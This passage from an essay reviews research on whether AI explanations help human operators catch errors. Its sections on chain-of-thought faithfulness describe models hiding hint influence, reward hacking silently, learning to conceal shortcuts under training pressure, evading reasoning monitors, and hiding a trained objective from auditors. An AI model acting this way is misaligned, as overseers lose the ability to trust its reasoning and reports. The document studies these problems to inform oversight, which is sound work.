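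Rudin notes that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, so they can look alike for every label, even if the system is always wrong. An operator could see much the same heatmap whether a network correctly labeled a picture of a dog or called it a flute. Researchers often demonstrate heatmap methods using only the correct label, which Rudin thinks can "instill a false sense of confidence" in both the method and the system. A display could partly guard against this by also showing the heatmap for the second most likely label. If the two matched, the operator would at least know that the heatmap did not explain the network's choice.

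Rudin also argues that no separate explanation can match a complex model everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator doesn't know when. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion is too strong, because a forecast that is right 90% of the time can be very useful. It is much less useful if the other 10% are the unusual cases in which the system tends to fail.

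An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong cause. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the software's predictions even though the software never uses race. Someone who believed the rule would be bad at predicting the software's output for people whose age or record was unusual for their racial group.

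Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly. In the criminal justice example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as a widely used commercial product. This approach suits tables of meaningful data but is much harder to apply to photographs, so the security officer at the gate will probably have to rely on heatmaps for some time.

### Heatmaps that do not depend on the model

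*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a simple test of heatmaps. A neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contain everything it has learned. The researchers replaced them with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and redrew the heatmap. A heatmap that hardly changes cannot show what the network learned.

An explanation that reflects how a model works should change when the model's weights change. For example, if a model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, one explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. Changing the weights necessarily changes this explanation, so it meets the requirement.

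Another version of the test compares the heatmaps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the heatmaps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Both methods had done well on other measures of quality.

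Such heatmaps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that an edge detector can produce a coherent picture unrelated to the model's decision. The officer might see a neat outline around the man's hand and phone regardless of what the system had learned about either.

Other methods pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that heatmaps changed when the network's parameters were randomized, if the method left the network's gradients unmodified. (A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes.) Passing does not show that a heatmap is correct, because a method that always highlighted the wrong half of the picture would pass if its highlights changed with the parameters. The test is most useful to purchasers, who could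 reject a product that fails it before any operator sees a heatmap.

### Misleading cues that nobody suspected

The students who studied the wolf classifier could recognize the snow in the highlighted patches. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what the misleading cue might be. They planted cues in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and measured how reliably explanations exposed that reliance.

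Three types of explanation were ineffective in tests when the user did not know which cue the model relied on, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background. These were feature attributions, explanations based on concepts such as stripes, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most to an output. A heatmap can highlight a grassy background, but it cannot show whether the model is relying on the blur or the grass. An operator who wrongly blames the grass will expect failures on lawns and miss failures in other photographs with blurred backgrounds.

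Feature attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a misleading cue when they did not. This could lead an operator to overrule the system in conditions it handles well. It also means engineers can't treat a highlighted cue as proof of a fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations do contain information about unknown cues, though often in a form that people cannot see. If so, a program that compares many explanations might detect a fault that an operator would miss when viewing them one at a time. Such a program would be useful as an automated alarm, but it would not improve the operator's understanding.

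### What a feature attribution cannot establish

Better drawing will not fix every problem with feature attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that a popular class of methods cannot reliably show how a model will respond to a change in its input. The class includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods. Both compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black picture or the average over the training data, and both have these properties:

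- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.

A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose a detector's confidence depends on the brightness *x* of the scene, according to

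*f*(*x*) = *x*(4 − *x*)

More light helps up to *x* = 2, after which glare makes things worse. The baseline is darkness, *x* = 0, and the current scene is *x* = 3. Completeness requires the score for brightness to be *f*(3) − *f*(0) = 3 − 0 = +3. But the slope is 4 − 2*x*, which is −2 at *x* = 3, so raising brightness to 3.1 lowers the output to 2.79. An operator who saw the score of +3 would naturally conclude that brightness is helping and that more light would help further.

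The score is correct as a comparison with darkness, but the operator cannot use it to predict what will happen if the scene gets a little brighter. A different detector with *g*(*x*) = *x* would also score +3, but its output would rise. The operator cannot tell from the score which of the two detectors is in use.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let *s*₁ be the guaranteed chance of a correct decision for every model with one behaviour, and *s*₂ the same for every model with the other. Then, for any complete and linear method,

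*s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The proof works by changing the model far from the input to give the attribution any chosen value, while leaving the model's behaviour near the input unchanged.

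This is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that SHAP is useless for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets, changed one feature at a time and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether small changes to it affected the model's output.

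The experiments with images are less relevant to operators than those with tables of data, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature. An operator looking at a heatmap sees a patch covering a hand or a snowbank, and changing one pixel rarely means anything to them. However, the theorem extends to groups of features, so looking at patches does not avoid the underlying problem.

The theorem does not apply to the restaurant-review program, because a sum of word scores isn't flexible enough to meet its conditions. Gradients still reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, and LIME and other local methods could outperform SHAP on simple tables of data, though no method did much better than guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated,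 but shows that scores for groups of features can succeed.

The most practical alternative is to query the model directly. Instead of interpreting the +3, someone can set brightness to 3.1, run the detector again and see the output fall. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a definite question, many such runs can beat more complex methods. An engineer can do thousands of runs overnight, but an operator could do them only if the interface allowed it, and would still have to think of changing the brightness.

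### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

A language model can describe a cause that no heatmap could show, such as blur or a rumour about the right answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether models do describe such causes. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint.

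Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. An operator reading it would have seen a full argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

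The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations usually help other models predict answers. That study used ordinary questions, where a sensible explanation often matches what determined the answer, while the hint tests used causes that no sensible explanation would contain. Self-explanations may therefore be more informative when the model behaves as people expect than when something strange has influenced it. In Mayne and colleagues' study, at least 5% of every model's explanations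 were misleading, and these could be especially harmful if they are concentrated in cases where something strange has influenced the model.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give several reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own answers. The model produces an explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. But they doubt the usual tests of faithfulness too, which remove the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. The model may still give the same answer from general knowledge, and removing words can make the input unnatural, which may itself change the model's behavior.

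Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports of how a model reached its answer. A doctor could usefully read a model's case for and against a diagnosis without believing that the text describes how the model works. This use helps a doctor who can judge the argument, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the model will follow a misleading hint.

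Training can make the reasoning more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge when hints had influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model still took shortcuts, but its reasoning disclosed most of them. It took undisclosed shortcuts in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had not been taught to acknowledge hints. Another method, meant to make the model less biased by hints, raised the figure to 99%.

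### Training that hides the shortcuts

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can also have the opposite effect, because the model can stop writing about shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements of this effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

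Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions, though it comes from only two runs.

Other developers have had the same problem. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour but led models to hide their intent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic repeatedly let training shape its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, by accident. It warns that misleading reasoning can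 make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models may learn to reason misleadingly if developers train them on such reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be useful. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers monitoring this reasoning one of its most effective safety techniques, so it avoids training directly against its monitors. Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Reasoning may be more revealing when the model needs to write it down to solve the problem.

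### When a clean explanation is worse than none

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions involved a shortcut at the start of Google's training run. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, the figures would work out roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
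| Shortcuts the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 911 | 920 |
| Chance that one of these involves a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

At the end of training, clean reasoning is still some evidence of an honest solution, since it lowers the chance of a shortcut from 12.6% to 5.0%. But an operator who had learned how far to trust clean reasoning at the start of training would underestimate the risk by a factor of four. The operator could not detect the change from the reasoning, and might reasonably become more relaxed after seeing fewer worrying passages.

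Whether this is worse than having no explanation depends on what the operator would otherwise do. Reading the reasoning does little harm if the operator also tests the solutions. An operator who tests only the solutions with suspicious reasoning will miss all 46 silent shortcuts, whereas testing half of all solutions at random would catch about 23 of them. But random testing would catch fewer shortcuts overall, about 63 compared with 80, and take far more work. So in Google's case, reading the reasoning would still have been better than nothing if the operator had time for only a few tests.

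When models rarely mention their shortcuts, reading explanations can uncover fewer failures than random testing. Without the extra training, the model that Turpin and colleagues studied acknowledged the influence of hints only about 10% of the time. An operator who investigated only those responses would find roughly a tenth of the shortcuts. By ignoring the reasoning and testing a random fifth of all responses, the operator would find about twice as many. If an organisation gives up random testing because the reasoning shows no sign of shortcuts, it will catch fewer failures than it would have with no explanations at all.

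### Whether explanations at least serve engineers

The evidence on unknown cues also casts some doubt on Wood's view that explanations are valuable to engineers. Engineers who do not suspect a blurred background may miss it too, however long they look at heatmaps. Rudin points out that an engineer with a separate explanation has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a more realistic test of the claim, from 2025. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective when asked. For example, the system wrongly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause.

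Three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and search its training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret, and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not find the objective.

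| | Successful teams | Unsuccessful team | Typical operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three days for one model | Three days for one model | Seconds or minutes for one output |
| Access | Parameters, training data and outputs | Outputs for any input they chose | The current output and its explanation |
| Tools | Analysis of internal activity, data searches, test prompts | Test prompts | Whatever the screen shows |
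| Reason to suspect a fault | Asked to look for one | Asked to look for one | Often none |

The game supports Wood's distinction between engineers and handlers, but it gives less support to explanations themselves. Searching the training data is ordinary investigation, and the successful teams could combine it with several other methods. The game also involved only four teams and one planted fault, so differences in skill or luck could have contributed to the fourth team's failure. Still, that team had far more time than an operator would and could ask the model anything.

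Engineers also have reason to be careful with models' explanations of their own behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers investigated cases of models sabotaging AI research, they read the models' reasoning but did not assume it was faithful. They also looked at what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. An operator who has only one output cannot compare it with similar runs.

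Engineers can still pass on what they learn to operators in a simpler form. For example, a team that spends three days finding out why a model adds chocolate to all kinds of recipes can tell users to check the recipes it writes.

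## Whether operators catch more AI errors when they see explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found a case where people who were better at predicting what a model would do were worse at correcting it, although that ability should help. Their *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people guessed the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model gave a fixed weight to each of a few facts about an apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and added up the results. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The model used two facts for some people and eight for others.

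People predicted a model's apartment prices best when the model used two facts and they could see its weights. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights did not follow the model detectably more closely than people who didn't. But when unusual features led the model to a badly wrong price, as happened with a few apartments, people who saw the weights corrected it less than people who didn't.

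An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the model adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It will price a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.6 million, and anyone who can see the weights can predict that figure exactly. To correct it, they have to realize that hardly anyone would pay an extra $600,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The weights do not contain this fact, and someone busy with the arithmetic may never think of it.

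Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers on the screen overloaded people. In a follow-up, they added a message pointing out the apartment's unusual features, and people who saw the weights did no worse than those who didn't. So an operator may gain more from a warning that a case is unusual than from an explanation of how the system works. A study that tested only ordinary apartments would have found no harm in showing the weights.

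### Pooled results

Haag combined experiments in which people sorted cases into categories, drawn from 27 articles. People who had an AI system with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this support would do better than about 70% of people without it.

Most of that benefit came from the AI's answers. People who also saw explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the answers alone, enough for the average person with explanations to outperform about 54% of those without. In the studies whose design and reporting were least likely to distort the result, the advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

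A true effect of 0.09 would also help explain why single experiments have contradictory results. A study that compares two separate groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most studies are far smaller, so by chance alone some will show that explanations help and others that they hurt.

An average near zero does not mean that explanations leave people's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability *p*. If explanations raise acceptance of its right outputs by *r* percentage points and of its wrong outputs by *w* points, average accuracy changes by

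*pr* − (1 − *p*)*w*

If operators accept both right and wrong outputs 10 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 6 points with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but not at all with one that is right half the time. Two research teams could therefore observe the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions because their AI systems differed in accuracy. Their results are comparable only if they report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

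*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked more broadly at how well people perform with AI, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations had no detectable effect on this shortfall.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice more often than they caught bad advice. This is a serious problem if a human supervisor is there to raise average accuracy, but it matters less if the supervisor is there to stop a few disastrous errors.

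### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and 113 radiologists in the United States. The workers looked for faults such as missing components in pictures of 200 circuit boards, and the radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

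Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the board or lung was to be sound, according to the AI. A random half also saw a heatmap of the places that had lowered the score. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound cases that people passed and the share of faulty ones that they caught.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, score and heatmap |
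|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy in both experiments, but only the factory workers caught more of the AI's errors. The share of errors the radiologists caught fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, and it could well be due to chance.

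The AI also made very few errors for people to catch. In the factory, it found 92.9% of the 28 defective boards, or 26. Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it passed 169 of the 172 sound boards, so it made five errors in all. The same calculation for the X-rays gives two missed lesions and three false alarms. The rates of overruling in the table therefore depend on how people reacted to just five images in each experiment, and other images might have given different rates.

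Measured by the number of correct decisions, nearly all of the improvement came from workers rejecting less of the AI's good advice. Factory workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of the 195 boards it had judged correctly, compared with about 3 for workers with heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps also caught about 4.8 of the AI's five errors, compared with about 4.3 for those without.

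That gain was still valuable. Workers who saw only the score found about 23 of the 28 defects, although the AI had flagged 26. They must have approved some boards with low scores because they couldn't see anything wrong. A heatmap would have shown them where to look. With heatmaps, 73% of workers achieved higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone, and workers still spent only about five seconds on each board, no longer than those who saw only the score.

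The radiologists improved in a similar way. Those with heatmaps wrongly overruled about 8 of the AI's 45 correct readings, compared with about 12 for those without, but they also caught fewer of its five errors, about 2.5 compared with 2.9. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms about healthy patients. If the AI had been right only half the time and the radiologists had accepted its right and wrong outputs at the same rates as in the study, the heatmaps would have raised their plain accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points instead of 8.

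Visual inspection suits heatmaps. A missing component is in one place, so a bright patch can mark it. The factory heatmaps marked how a board differed from a faultless one, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Workers who saw a patch over a speck of dust could quickly dismiss the alarm, the kind of easy check that Fok and Weld consider necessary. The workers also knew the products well, averaging almost 14 years' experience, although untrained people recruited online improved nearly as much (6.3 points, against 7.7 for the workers).

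A highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge. The radiologist knows where to look but still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion, and the heatmap adds only a hint that the AI found it suspicious. This may be why the heatmaps made radiologists agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

Whether the factory heatmaps worked as explanations is also debatable. Workers could see from the score that something might be wrong, and from the heatmap where it might be. An arrow pointing to the suspected fault might have helped just as much without explaining how the AI had reached its score, but Senoner and colleagues did not test one. The distinction hardly matters to a factory manager, but the experiment gives little reason to expect explanations to help with decisions that do not depend on finding a particular spot.

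### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect people from an AI's systematic errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions and viewed X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

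Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, such as areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age. In principle, these clinicians could have spotted the bias, just as the students could when they noticed the snow behind the wolves.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
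|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnoses, not acceptance of the AI's advice, so their nearest measure of errors caught is accuracy in the biased cases. The biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and heatmaps recovered about 2 of those. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may have given worthwhile protection or none. Even with a recovery of 7.2 points, the clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

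The results probably differ from those of the wolf experiment in large part because the participants had different goals. The students were looking for the classifier's criterion, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Most of the clinicians also did not know that an AI model could be biased in this way, so they were unlikely to see a heatmap over the ribs as evidence of a flaw.

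An accurate explanation can also mislead its reader. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not radiologists. An AI suggested one finding for each chest X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. The combination also helped accuracy most overall.

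Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake.

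Kayser and colleagues found that, across their cases, explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice and did harm otherwise. This is a problem for developers because a system that writes more accurate explanations will also make its wrong suggestions more convincing, unless the explanations get worse whenever the suggestion is wrong. An operator could learn to treat a clumsy explanation as a warning, but this would stop working once an update improved the writing.

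### Written explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources and took contradictions within an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

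The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and raised reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than when they saw no explanation. This last finding is less certain because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in the models' answers rather than assigning them at random, and questions that lead a model to contradict itself may differ in other ways.

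Theta was wrong as often as it was right, so the effects of explanations on right and wrong answers would tend to cancel out when accuracy is averaged. With a model that is usually right, the same behaviour would raise average accuracy. Participants who saw explanations or sources were also more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake.

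In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tried to prevent participants from relying on their own knowledge to judge AI answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

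| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw no explanation accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. This gap grew to 21 points both for people who read the model's full reasoning and for people who read arguments on both sides. Those who read the full reasoning accepted far more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides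 help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a milder conclusion.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, too, people with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. The other groups ranged from 40.9% with arguments on both sides to 43.9% with one-sided arguments. The researchers attribute the no-explanation group's high rate to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every group had limited knowledge.

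Each group had only 25 people, so each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 7 points. The 7-point drop with arguments on both sides and the 4-point rise with one-sided arguments could therefore easily be chance. The increases of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers are roughly two standard errors, making them the best-supported result in the table. The study is weak evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers, though arguments on both sides are worth testing in a larger study.

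More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. When they thought it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Unhelpful reasoning mostly came with wrong answers, so confusion was a useful warning sign in this study. One-sided arguments received the highest ratings for helpfulness, 83% compared with 57% for the full reasoning, even though a different model wrote them afterwards and they could not have shown how the original model reached its answer.

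People may sometimes catch more AI errors when they see a probability than when they read an explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave fluent explanations, and 37.5% when they saw the model's own estimate of the chance that it was right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but dropped the phrase when they revised the paper in August 2026. The differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support they tested just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and they now conclude that no single kind always works. The comparison is still worth repeating with more people, because a probability is quick to read and could help an operator decide which outputs to check first.

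### Screening new ideas

The experiments so far used questions with a known answer. Many organisations also want advice on matters of judgment, such as which proposals to fund. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 real entries to a competition for ideas to improve health equity. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's recommendation to accept or reject each entry, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

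Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave a talk on the experiment in November 2026 for the research group TECHNIS. According to the abstract, the AI's recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, as judged against an independent panel of experts, but adding rationales eliminated that improvement even though it led screeners to follow the recommendations more often.

Agreement rose especially when the AI recommended rejection, so screeners turned down many more entries that the expert panel would have advanced. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' explanation that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", the cases where a person refuses bad advice. Screeners read the persuasive text instead of checking the entries themselves.

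Mistaken rejections are also the errors an organisation is least likely to discover. If screeners advance a weak idea, someone will probably examine it again at the next stage, but a good idea they reject usually gets no further review. The same is true of a system that helps a hospital decide which patients need no further tests.

The experiment counted a rejection as wrong if a panel of experts liked the entry, but nobody knows which of the 48 ideas would have worked. The factory study avoids this limitation because a missing component on a circuit board is an objective fault. The screeners who followed GPT-4 may occasionally have been right and the panel wrong, though this would not explain why screeners agreed with the panel more when they saw the same recommendations without a rationale.

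### Why the effects cancel out

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, suggests how one explanation can both help and hurt. The researchers asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong, and showed some of them feature attributions. People gave their own answer first, so the researchers could count how often someone abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. This measure is stricter than counting how often people accept wrong outputs, which includes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

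People who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often, after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. But they also tended to think the AI was more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with making the mistake more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

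Matschak and colleagues varied only whether people saw explanations, not their trust or sense of responsibility, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption. People inclined to defer to machines may both trust them more and copy their errors. Still, the account fits the small average effects in Haag's analysis. Organisations often keep a human operator so that someone remains responsible for the outcome. If the account is right, an explanation could make that person feel less responsible, which accuracy figures would not show.

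One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's, as in the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. But more frequent disagreement with the AI doesn't show that a remedy works. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender-related words and others highlighted task-relevant words. People who saw the gender-related words highlighted suspected bias and overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate. An operator who became more suspicious in this way would look more vigilant to a manager but would be no better at telling which outputs were wrong.

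## Whether experience with a system teaches more than explanations do

Wood's handler learns to predict a system by working with it, much as an owner learns to read a dog. If that is the better way to learn, people who practise on a system should predict it more accurately than people who see its explanations. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) compared practice with explanations in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They used a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which answers written questions about photographs. They nicknamed it Vicki.

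Vicki's answers followed patterns that an attentive person could learn. When asked the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, Vicki might name the main colour in the photograph, even if it showed no can. It also answered many questions from their first few words alone.

### Fifty examples with feedback

The researchers recruited 280 people online and showed each of them 100 photographs, each paired with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some people predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photographs, some participants received feedback after every prediction. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

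| | Predicted whether Vicki would be right | Predicted Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% (always say "right") | 31.4% (always give Vicki's favourite answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People who practised with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Explanations made no detectable difference, with or without feedback. Some people saw Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw one of two kinds of heatmap.

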